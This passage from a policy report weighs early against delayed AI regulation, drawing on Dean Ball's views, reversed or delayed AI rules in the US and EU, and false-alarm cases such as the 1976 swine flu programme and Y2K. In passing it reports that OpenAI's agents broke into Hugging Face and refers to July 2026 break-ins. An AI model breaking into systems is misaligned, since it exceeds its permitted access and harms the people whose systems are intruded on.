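Ball's argument for waiting, unlike many, does not depend on transformative AI being far away. He is an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, and in 2025 he spent five months at the White House as the main staff writer of the government's AI plan. In the 80,000 Hours interview he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 per cent or more. He expects it to change government so much that he compares the task ahead to writing a new constitution. He thinks AI is unlikely to turn on humanity, and he expects physical equipment and institutions to take a long time to catch up with what AI systems can do.

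His main argument is that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early choices narrow later ones. He doesn't know whether AI companies will end up like utilities selling a standard product or like Standard Oil, the monopoly that American courts broke up in 1911. A rule that suits one of these futures may help bring about the other. He therefore accepts small steps now but rejects ambitious ones.

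He also thinks nobody yet knows what the technology will look like. Existing systems are poor at picking up new skills on the job. Developers might solve this by giving a model a much larger working memory, which would leave governing it much the same as before. Or they might build models that change themselves continually as they learn. A safety test might then be a poor guide to the same system a few days later, and the rules would need to be quite different. Ball wouldn't want a law that assumed either outcome. He holds public policy to a higher standard of confidence than his own investments, and says being 60 or 70 per cent sure of a picture of the future is not enough to impose it on everyone.

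In terms of the earlier inequality, Ball is arguing that *f* is low even if *p* is high. This is a serious argument against detailed rules on how systems must work. It is weaker against a rule that would be useful in both of his futures, such as a duty to report accidents, and he agrees that some measures are good in either.

He also believes that democratic government should mostly respond to needs the public already feels, and that there are good reasons not to want officials who act before voters see a need. This is hard to dispute as a description of how Washington works, but it is good advice only if the public notices a danger early enough for the government to respond in time. Britain's experience in March 2020 shows how much a week can matter when a danger grows quickly.

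Ball makes an exception for post-quantum cryptography. Mathematicians have shown that a large enough quantum computer could break the codes that now protect bank transfers and private messages. No such machine exists yet, but researchers have designed codes to resist one. The American standards agency began choosing among them in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024, and Apple already uses such codes in its messaging service. The threat and the remedy are both well defined, and the new codes do little harm if quantum computers take another 30 years. Ball thinks parts of biosecurity and cybersecurity are similar, though less well defined, and would prepare for those early too. His exception covers much of what this report calls capacity but very little of what it calls binding rules.

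His change of mind about California's AI bills shows how he applies the standard. He strongly opposed the first version of SB 1047 but only moderately opposed the final one. He thought the bill's liability provisions came too soon, doubted that anyone understood the catastrophic risks well enough, and disliked defining models by the computing used to train them. Within about a month of the last amendments, he tried o1-preview and concluded that superhuman ability in mathematics or programming was close. The danger now seemed nearer and clearer to him, and he had also come to understand SB 1047's supporters better. He backed SB 53 even though it still relies on a computing threshold, which he expects to "age really poorly".

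This is a rare case of someone waiting for information, getting it and acting on it. Acting still took about 16 months, from o1-preview to the day SB 53 took effect, even though the bill's drafters had most of a text to work from. If abilities were doubling every four months, as British testers have since found for cyber tasks, they doubled four times in that period. A government that starts drafting only when the evidence arrives needs to be confident that it has that much time.

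Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball, made the case for acting early. He argued that waiting risks missing the deadline, while a government that starts early can see how its rules work and revise them each year. He also doubted that clarity would ever come, because the technology will still be changing when the danger arrives. Part of this case is supported by Ball's own worry that AI companies will become so rich that ordinary people lose their influence over society, which could happen without any regulation. Path dependence is therefore a reason to be careful about rules, but leaving the market alone also commits a country to a path. The choice depends partly on how easily a government can repeal a rule it regrets.

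### Lighter rules and narrower ones

The costs measured in this section come from heavy interventions. Japan closed an industry that had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity, the GDPR applied to almost every firm that handles personal data, and drug companies may not sell a medicine until the regulator approves it. SB 53 requires a few of the richest companies in the world to publish plans that most of them were already publishing voluntarily. Nobody has measured its cost, but it can't plausibly be on the same scale, and a legislator can learn almost nothing about it from the record of the GDPR.

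A low-cost rule may also achieve little. In the two-period example, a rule that costs a tenth as much and prevents a tenth as much harm passes or fails the test at the same point as the full rule. A company can comply with a transparency law by publishing a poor safety plan and following it. Transparency duties are worth more for what officials learn from them, because a regulator that has read a company's plans and incident reports for three years can write a better rule in the fourth. The case for adopting these duties early is strong for the same reason as the case for building capacity early.

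Another reply is that strict law was right for nuclear weapons, even though too much caution about nuclear power stations did harm and both depend on the same physics. The deaths that Neidell and colleagues attribute to more expensive electricity are an argument against shutting down power stations, but not for leaving weapons unregulated. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries might have the bomb by 1975. Nine have it now, and the 1968 treaty against its spread, with the inspections that support it, probably helped limit the number.

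Governments could treat nuclear power and nuclear weapons differently because inspectors can tell them apart. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons generally need about 90 per cent. There is no comparable measurement for AI yet. The same model may help one user design a vaccine and another design a pathogen, and the amount of computing used to train it is a poor predictor of either use. Until testers can measure dangerous abilities directly, any strict law on AI development will restrict a good deal of harmless work.

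## Whether a premature rule can be undone

The asymmetry argument depends on an early rule doing only small and bounded harm, which is true only if a government can get rid of a rule it regrets. The two-period example represented the risk that it can't as *q*, the chance that a rule outlives the reason for it. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, expect regulatory regimes to be "much stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect", but give no measurements. Since 2023 governments and companies have reversed or postponed several early measures on AI. Most of these were easy to reverse, and none was reversed or postponed mainly because people had learned the danger was smaller than they thought.

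### Pledges, orders, rules, laws and treaties

| Instrument | Who can end it | Who can block that | Who gains if it stays | Money already spent on complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | The company | Nobody outside it | The public, and competitors that made no pledge | Little, mostly staff time |
| Executive order | The president | Hardly anyone | Officials whose work depends on it | Little, until agencies turn it into rules |
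| Agency rule | The agency, after public comment | Courts, if someone sues | Firms that have complied, and firms that sell the remedy | Often large |
| Statute | The legislature | Either chamber, usually the executive, sometimes a few committee leaders | The groups it protects, the agency that enforces it, firms that have complied | Often large, and some of it before the law takes effect |
| Treaty | Any country, for itself | Nobody, as a rule | Countries that fear a rival's programme | Abandoned projects and lost time |

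In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause work on stronger models if it could not make them safe enough under its own policy. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It did not need the approval of a regulator or court. The change has a reasonable defence, because a developer that pauses alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But anyone who had counted on the pledge as a preparation lost it during the kind of race in which it would have been useful.

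President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make developers report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring regular reports. The department had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and his administration did not pursue the rule. The testing institute that the department had set up just after Biden's order survived the change of administration, and in June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a changed brief.

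The rule would have been harder to remove if the department had finished it. An American agency that wants to repeal a rule normally has to publish its plan, invite comments and give reasons that satisfy a court. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Insurers, which pay for injuries, sued to keep it, and in 1983 all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the regulators had not given good enough reasons for abandoning airbags.

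Spending on compliance can also lead companies that opposed a rule to want it kept. The Environmental Protection Agency adopted limits on mercury from power stations in 2012, over the objections of much of the industry. In June 2015 the Supreme Court held that the agency should have considered the cost first, but by then most plants had complied or were close to it. When a later administration reopened the legal basis for the limits in 2018, the utilities' associations asked it to leave the limits in place, because their members had already spent more than $18 billion to meet them.

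Treaties are easier to leave than many laws are to repeal. The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002 after giving six months' notice, and President Bush did not ask the Senate. But one country cannot rewrite a treaty alone, so a treaty that covered the wrong kind of AI might well stay unchanged until a country left. If that country had complied for ten years while a rival cheated, leaving would free it from the treaty's limits but would not restore its former position relative to the rival.

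### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 as a law about uses of AI. Software that screened job applicants would face strict duties, for example, and a spam filter would not. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme because each can be built into thousands of products. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recounts that the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group he works for, pointed out the gap in August 2021. National governments began discussing it that November. They added provisions on general-purpose AI to their common position on 6 December 2022, a week after ChatGPT appeared. The European Parliament drafted its own, stricter version in June 2023, and negotiators reached an agreement on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session.

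Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, say that the popularity of general-purpose AI surprised legislators. Uuk, whose institute lobbied for the new provisions, replies that ChatGPT only made a known problem impossible to ignore. Leicht is more critical. In *A Moving Target*, he argues that the drafters repeatedly wrote rules for current technology, which then changed. In his account, they first wrote rules for finished systems, then added thresholds based on the computing used in training, just before developers began to get much of their improvement from computing used when models answer questions.

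Whichever account is right, legislators could rebuild part of the Act fairly easily between 2021 and 2023, because it was still a draft and no company had to comply with it yet. Changing it after adoption took much more work. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties began in stages. The strictest, for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, were due on 2 August 2026. The technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them. The preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which officials call the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives this as the reason for delaying the high-risk duties.

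The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. Parliament and the national governments both had to approve it, and a dispute over the rules for products pushed their agreement from late April into May. Parliament's committees then backed the deal by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on digital omnibus gets green light*. Even with this broad support, the Omnibus came into force only on 27 July 2026, eight months after it was proposed and six days before the deadline it had to move.

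| Part of the AI Act | Original start | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring and manipulation | February 2025 | No change |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | No change |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and disclosing deepfakes | August 2026 | No change |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
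| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |

The Omnibus also softened a duty to train staff in using AI and moved machinery from the Act's direct scope to the law on machine safety. Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and most of them will now apply to companies from the end of 2027. If she is right, the EU has delayed the mistake without correcting it. The delay can't be fully reversed either, because a high-risk system sold before the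 new date is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, as are later copies of the same type and model. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without meeting the requirements, though systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply.

The duties on general-purpose models, which legislators added late, were in use by the end of 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what they had changed since. The Commission had been able to fine such companies only since August, and nobody knows yet whether it will. But if critics had persuaded the EU to repeal these duties when it agreed to the delay, answering would have been voluntary.

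### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024 while asking the legislature to revisit it. The law would have required companies that use AI in decisions about jobs, loans or housing to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess each system's impact every year, and report problems to the attorney general. Lawmakers failed to agree on changes in 2025, and in a special session they only delayed the start from February to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

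Outside pressure then sped up the repeal. Elon Musk's xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the federal Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. On 27 April a judge approved an agreement that the state would temporarily not enforce the law. A replacement prepared by a working group reached the legislature on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) notes that some consumer advocates had also criticised the original law. Even so, repeal took two years, although the governor had doubts about the law when he signed it and it had not yet applied to anyone.

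Colorado repealed its earlier AI law without ever applying it. The new law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments. Companies must tell people when AI materially influences an important decision, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days, and, on request, offer a review by a person with authority to overrule the system, where that is commercially reasonable. These duties start on 1 January 2027, but enforcement will start later. The state has agreed not to act on anything that happens before the court rules on xAI's request to block the law, or in the two weeks after the ruling. xAI does not have to make that request until the attorney general finishes the detailed rules, which he had not done by late October 2026.

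Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that some companies had built programmes around the old law's yearly assessments, or had adopted a recognised safety framework because it would have helped them defend themselves in court. The new law offers no such defence. The firm advises keeping the programmes as good practice, which is sensible, but the companies might have spent the money differently. The amount wasted is unknown. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, complains that the state has published no estimate of what the new rules will cost either. The Chamber wants another twelve months before they apply.

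### Rules that outlive their reasons

In each of these cases, somebody had to act to remove or delay a rule. A sunset clause instead ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Such clauses have a mixed record. The American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994 for ten years, lapsed on schedule in 2004. The Patriot Act of 2001 put an end date on 16 surveillance powers. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in March 2020. Congress also created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981, renewed it more than a dozen times, and made it permanent in 2015.

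A few famous laws are not a representative sample, but they suggest that a sunset clause ends a law when its opponents are better organised than its beneficiaries, whether or not the law still has a purpose. Rebecca Kysar, an American legal scholar, argues in *Lasting Legislation* (2011) that temporary laws also give lobbyists and legislators repeated occasions to make deals with each other. In 1976, Colorado became the first state to schedule its agencies for review or abolition. Dozens of others followed, but several later gave up, partly because the reviews took a lot of time and closed few sizeable agencies.

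Expiry dates for AI rules are also hard to choose. A rule that expires in 2031 may lapse in the year it is needed, if transformative AI comes then. A law can also become stricter when one of its provisions expires. Colorado's new law usually gives a company 60 days to correct a violation before the state sues, but this grace period ends in 2030 unless legislators extend it.

The total volume of regulation seldom shrinks. The US Code of Federal Regulations grew from about 23,000 pages in 1960 to about 185,000 in 2016. In 2017 President Trump told agencies to remove two rules for every new one, but four years later the code was about as long as before, and President Biden revoked the instruction on his first day. *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations* (Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto, 2020) estimated that the American economy would have been about 25 per cent larger in 2012 if regulation had stayed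 at its 1980 level. The paper measured regulation by counting words such as "shall" and "must", and left out benefits that don't appear in output, such as cleaner air, so its estimate can't show that the rules were a mistake. The code's growth also doesn't show that any single rule is hard to repeal, since many rules last because people still want them. It does show that agencies rarely remove old rules unprompted, so a government that planned to revise its AI rules every year would be unusual.

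### A promise not to regulate

A decision not to regulate can also be hard to undo if a legislature writes it into law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped American states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Leicht thinks nobody knows enough yet to write comprehensive AI rules, but he was still glad the moratorium was removed. He argues that a legislature that limits its own options is badly placed when it may need to act urgently at any moment. He also thinks the contest was closer than the vote suggests.

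If the moratorium had passed, Congress would have needed another statute to lift it early, and companies would have had strong reasons to oppose one. California's SB 53, signed three months after the moratorium failed, would probably have been among the first laws it stopped. In the two-period example, the moratorium would have added a third choice, which is to wait and give up the right to act on what one learns. That choice loses the option value that makes waiting attractive, so it is hard to see why someone who wants to wait for information would choose it.

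The White House then pursued a similar aim with a weaker instrument, a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Justice Department's action against Colorado followed from that policy. Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says the pressure probably helped bring about the repeal. The next president can quickly revoke the order, but that won't restore Colorado's first law.

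### What repeal does not bring back

President Bush's limit on federal money for stem-cell research, which Chesterman gives as an example of a harmful restriction, lasted from 2001 until President Obama lifted it with one signature in March 2009. Lifting it did not give American laboratories back those eight years, though California's voters had made up part of the loss by approving $3 billion for the research in 2004. Similarly, if the EU repealed the GDPR tomorrow, most of the German developers who decided not to launch apps because of it would already have moved on.

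The earlier arithmetic assumed that a repealed rule costs nothing further. Suppose instead that a rule adopted in period one leaves a lasting loss of 5, half its cost per period. Even if the government can repeal the rule freely, acting early is then better only when late action would miss more than 75 per cent of the harm, rather than 50 per cent. If an unneeded rule also has an even chance of surviving, acting early is never better with these figures. Very large harms would still outweigh a loss of this size.

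The loss from a premature rule that is later repealed depends on what the rule stopped. A duty to publish a safety plan stops very little, so a company loses some staff time. A ban on training large models would scatter research teams and might send some abroad, and repealing it would not bring them back. People can also permanently lose protection while a rule is suspended. A Colorado applicant turned down by a biased system in the summer of 2026 gains nothing from duties that begin in January 2027, though older discrimination law may still help.

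### Easy to undo, easy to lose

A rule that is easy to undo does less damage if it proves mistaken, but it may also be repealed before the danger comes. If the Biden order had not been revoked, its reporting duty could have been in its second year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A repealed rule does no more good than one that no longer fits, so a high chance of repeal lowers *f* in the earlier inequality. A rule that imposes little burden can still be worth adopting against a very large harm, even if it is likely to be repealed. But if the rule has an even chance of being repealed first, a government with no other preparation has an even chance of facing the danger with nothing in place.

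An election ended the Biden order, competition ended Anthropic's pledge, and a lawsuit and federal pressure helped to end Colorado's first law. The EU's delay came from late standards, and the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents it as a step towards competitiveness. Some of the complaints behind these decisions were sound, since companies can't follow standards that don't exist. But a rule that gives way to such pressure will do so whether or not the danger is real, and the pressure will probably be strongest when AI is most valuable.

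The AI Act sets the duties and fines for general-purpose models in the statute and leaves the details, which are meant to change, to a code of practice that officials can update without reopening the law. Nearly a thousand participants helped draft the code, which was published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Meta declined and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both are still bound by the Act's duties and must show in some other way that they meet them.

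## False alarms, public belief and democratic preparation

Preparations survive political pressure only if somebody defends them, and voters seldom defend measures against something they don't expect. Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with how those counties voted for president. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief money after a disaster but not for money spent on preparing for one, even though the paper estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about 15 dollars of later damage. Politicians who prepare for transformative AI should expect similarly little reward from voters, and may also be blamed if nothing happens.

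A false alarm wastes money, and people who act on a warning and see nothing happen may also ignore the next one, which may be right. The earlier inequality leaves out this second effect. Let *t* be the drop in the chance that the public accepts a later preparation, and *V* what that preparation would be worth. Raising the alarm now then has an extra expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *t* × *V*. If *p* is 20 per cent, *V* is 50 and a false alarm cuts the chance of acceptance by ten percentage points, the extra cost is 4, so a preparation priced at 10 costs 14 in total. If the cut is 50 points, the extra cost is 20. For most capacity, *t* is close to zero, because steps such as hiring a few testers don't alarm the public. It could be large for a restriction on development, which a government would have to justify in public.

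### Icy roads and tornadoes

Most of the evidence on *t* comes from weather warnings. About three out of four American tornado warnings are false alarms, so people in some places have heard many of them.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested the effect in a laboratory. Some 350 students decided on each of 60 imaginary nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads bare on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20 per cent. A computer aid gave more cautious advice to some groups than to others. With a 10 per cent threshold, it recommended salting on 56 nights, 38 of which were false alarms. With the correct 20 per cent threshold, it recommended salting on 45 nights, 29 of which were false alarms. Students given the more cautious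 advice followed it less often, and their average trust in the forecasts was 2.3 on a six-point scale, compared with 2.6 at the correct threshold. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* calls the effect moderate.

An aid that advised action only when the chance of freezing reached 40 per cent kept the students' trust but hardly changed what they did. Telling them the chance of freezing along with the advice helped more than reducing false alarms. It improved both their decisions and their trust, probably because a 25 per cent forecast does not look wrong when the night stays mild. An earlier experiment by the same two researchers gives a reason to worry about bad early forecasts, since people who lost trust because of them did not regain it when the forecasts improved.

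Field studies disagree about whether any of this happens with real storms. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 households soon after 17 severe-weather events between 2008 and 2010. In counties where a larger share of warnings had been false, fewer people had protected themselves. The study's coefficients imply that when this share was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a household took any protective action were about 18 per cent lower, and the odds that it took shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39 per cent lower. The paper also cites an economic analysis of casualty records that linked high false-alarm ratios to a 29 to 40 per cent greater likelihood of death and injury.

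Trainor and his colleagues urge caution about their result, and only 11 per cent of the households they tried to reach gave an interview. Nearly two-thirds of the people interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings were false in most of their counties. Their ratings also did not follow the actual proportion of false warnings. It is hard to see how false alarms could have worn down people who hadn't noticed them, so some other difference between the counties may explain the result.

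In four online surveys of 4,162 people in the American Southeast, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019, *Cry Wolf Effect?*) found no link between a county's rate of false tornado warnings and whether people took protective action. The average respondent lived in a county where about 87 per cent of warnings had been false. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to shelter. Lim and her colleagues conclude that fears of a complacent public "may be overblown".

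Together, these studies suggest that *t* is small for tornadoes, but false alarms have clearly frustrated people in some places. After many false alarms from the emergency siren in Carnation, Washington, a resident told Nautilus that she and others were experiencing the cry-wolf effect. She leaves town every Wednesday, when the authorities test the siren.

Warnings about transformative AI differ from tornado warnings in two ways that probably make *t* larger. Sheltering takes a household a few minutes, while an AI law may cost a firm money for years. People in tornado country also know that tornadoes are real, because some warnings come true, whereas nobody has yet seen the event that AI forecasters warn about. But Trainor's interviews suggest that people can forgive a reasonable mistake. When he and his colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41 per cent described a forecast that had not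 come true and 35 per cent described a warning with no good reason behind it. If a government explains its reasons, people are less likely to see a failed warning as unjustified.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with influenza, and one died. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that several had caught a strain resembling the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Blood tests showed that the strain had spread among more than 200 recruits. Nobody under 50 had any immunity to it.

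Officials had to decide quickly because manufacturers, who grew flu vaccine in fertilised eggs, had just finished the year's supply. If they slaughtered the roosters, as they usually did, they could make no more for several months. On 13 March the CDC sent the health secretary a memorandum recommending vaccine for the whole population. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, quote its reasoning that the administration "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Ford accepted this asymmetry argument. He announced the programme beside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the country's two most famous vaccine scientists, and Congress provided $135 million.

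The manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government protected them against lawsuits, and vaccinations began on 1 October. About 45 million people had the injection in ten weeks. Then doctors began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder that can cause paralysis, among the vaccinated. About 450 people developed it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Long Shadow of the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccine ‘Fiasco’*, and the CDC estimates one additional case per 100,000 vaccinations. Officials stopped the programme on 16 December. The virus had never spread beyond Fort Dix, and in February 1977 the new health secretary dismissed David Sencer, the CDC's director.

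The programme cost about $3 for each person vaccinated, a small price for protection against another 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), which the new secretary commissioned, concludes that the officials' mistake was to treat two decisions as one. Because of the roosters, they had to decide within about two weeks whether to make the vaccine, but they could have decided later whether to inject it. One member of the CDC's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it. Another member described the committee's thinking as a four-cell table in which the only bad outcome was a pandemic without a programme. The committee counted an unnecessary programme as harmless, so its reasoning left out side effects.

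Sencer and Millar, who worked on the programme, reply that if the government had waited for proof of an epidemic, the disease would have spread faster than anyone could vaccinate. They still think it is better to err on the side of overreaction when lives are at stake. Sencer was defending his own decision, but the objection is reasonable if vaccination takes months. It is weaker once a government knows that it can give 45 million injections in ten weeks.

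Neustadt and Fineberg add that the experts refused to estimate the probability of a pandemic because they thought it unscientific. They told the politicians that a pandemic was a strong possibility but that its probability was unknown. Ford therefore had no estimate to lower as quiet months passed, and he had not said what would make him stop. A summer without a case gave him no reason to change course, since a pandemic was still possible.

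The damage to trust is harder to measure than the damage to health. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* quotes the view that the affair caused a lasting public backlash against flu vaccination. Neustadt and Fineberg, writing much closer to the events, thought the effect on the general public was small, but admitted that nobody had good information about it. They were sure there had been an effect in Washington. When the health department asked Congress in 1978 for a much smaller flu programme costing $15 million in its first year, some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed at a plan "from the same folks who brought us swine flu". In this case *t* was largest among the legislators who had to vote for the next preparations.

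The false alarm also had useful results. According to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, American officials before 1976 mostly planned for a pandemic only after somebody had found a new virus. In the autumn of 1977, staff who had worked on the failed programme began planning before one was found. They also kept a better system for detecting side effects, which had revealed those caused by the programme itself.

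### The millennium bug

Programmers had long saved space by storing years as two digits, so many computers would read the year 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent years finding and correcting this fault, known as Y2K. John Koskinen, who led the government's effort, said American organisations spent about $100 billion, including about $8.5 billion by federal agencies (Nextgov, *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says*, 1999). The Commerce Department put the figure at $114 billion for 1995 to 2001, with a peak of $32 billion in 1998 (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Is Putting Y2K Behind It, Commerce Dept. Says*). Estimates of the worldwide total are much less certain. Koskinen put it at $200 billion, while Slate gives a range of about $300 billion to $500 billion.

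Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. People would have seen the same result whether the Y2K repairs had worked or the danger had never been serious.

The people who did the work were sure that it had been necessary. An executive of the telephone company Bell Atlantic, which had spent close to $400 million, told Nextgov (1999) that the company's tests had found serious faults. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated the effort between countries, said that the bug would otherwise have disrupted daily life in many parts of the world. In Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000), the chairman of a House subcommittee argued that the federal money had been well spent because company boards, which would never squander hundreds of millions, had spent heavily too. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the boards were listening to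 the same consultants as the government and feared the same lawsuits.

Sceptics pointed to countries such as Italy, which had done much less and had little trouble. That comparison is also imperfect, because countries that started late could install fixes that software companies had already written for others. A careful inquiry might have settled how much of the spending was needed. According to Slate, *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, avoided looking closely at whether the money was well spent.

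Y2K was an unusually easy danger to prepare for. Everyone knew the date, engineers could find the fault by testing, and each company would suffer if it failed to fix its own systems. Governments preparing for transformative AI have none of these advantages. If they succeed, they should expect the public to be as ungrateful as it was after Y2K.

### Recognising either error

The Israeli political scientist Moshe Maor has tried to define these errors precisely. In *Policy Overreaction* (2012), he describes overreaction as a policy that imposes costs on society without enough benefit to offset them. In *Policy Persistence, Risk Estimation and Policy Underreaction* (2014), he describes underreaction as responding too slowly, too little or not at all to a growing risk or opportunity. For overreaction, he separates objective costs and benefits from perceived ones.

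| | Objective costs | Objective benefits | What people perceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | About $135 million and some 450 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome | Protection against a strain that never spread; better monitoring of vaccines | A fiasco, at least in Washington |
| Y2K | Roughly $100 billion in the United States | An unknown number of failures prevented | Hype, to many people, and then nothing much |

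Perception is a poor guide to what the Y2K and 1976 swine flu programmes cost. Y2K cost several hundred times as much, yet Congress spent longer blaming those behind the swine flu programme for its cost. The swine flu programme had identifiable victims, and newspapers had wrongly reported its cost as $1.9 billion.

A different weakness of the objective test is that the costs and benefits are known only afterwards. Judged by its results, the swine flu programme was an overreaction. But officials had to choose in March, and a 1 per cent chance of an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would have meant 1,000 expected deaths, more than twice the number of Guillain-Barré cases. On that arithmetic, it was reasonable to make the vaccine, but not to inject it into 45 million healthy people before the virus had spread if a stockpile would have given most of the same protection. So whether a government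 overreacted depends on the alternatives it rejected as well as the outcome.

Hindsight also distorts how people judge underreaction. If the CDC had done nothing in 1976, the virus would still have died out, and nobody would have called the inaction a mistake. Officials who ignore a danger that has a 1 per cent chance of occurring will appear to have been right 99 per cent of the time.

Neustadt and Fineberg's recommendation addresses part of this problem. They wanted officials to publish the assumptions behind a decision when they make it, and to say what evidence, by what date, would make them change course and what they would do instead. Later critics can then check whether the assumptions were reasonable and whether the officials did what they said they would. A government that restricts AI development because of a forecast could do the same, using the forecast's dates. Without such a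 record, each side will judge the decision by whether a disaster followed.

### Whether AI warnings have worn out

Some warnings about AI already look like false alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The 2023 letter asking for a pause on large AI experiments looks premature even to Koh and Sanguanmoo, who favour limits in principle.

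Most warnings about catastrophe have no date, however, so a year without disaster cannot refute them. Suppose a forecaster puts the danger at 3 per cent a year, and a listener thinks it equally likely that the forecaster is right and that there is no danger. After five years without disaster, the listener should still think there is a 46 per cent chance that the forecaster is right. If the forecaster had claimed a 50 per cent chance of disaster within those five years, the figure would be 33 per cent. When no disaster occurs, confident short-term predictions lose credibility much faster than modest ones, and they also get more attention.

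The public showed little sign of having tired of warnings about AI by 2025. If it had, concern would have fallen, but in Pew Research Center's surveys the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was 50 per cent in June 2025. That measure mixes fear of catastrophe with worries about jobs and privacy, so it cannot show that people believe the most extreme warnings.

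Most people also don't seem to think AI is weak. In an Elon University survey of 500 Americans who use language models, published in March 2025, 49 per cent said the models were smarter than themselves. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues report that in 2023 the median American adult expected sentient AI within five years. Few AI researchers would have agreed, and a sentient system would not necessarily be transformative. Still, ordinary voters do not need persuading that large changes may be close.

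Support for rules is broad. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, 80 per cent of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and 9 per cent wanted faster development with fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, found in autumn 2025 that 64 per cent thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. The institute is an advocacy group and chose its own questions, and neither survey asked people to give up anything they would notice. All of these polls came before the break-ins of July 2026, which may have raised the demand for rules further.

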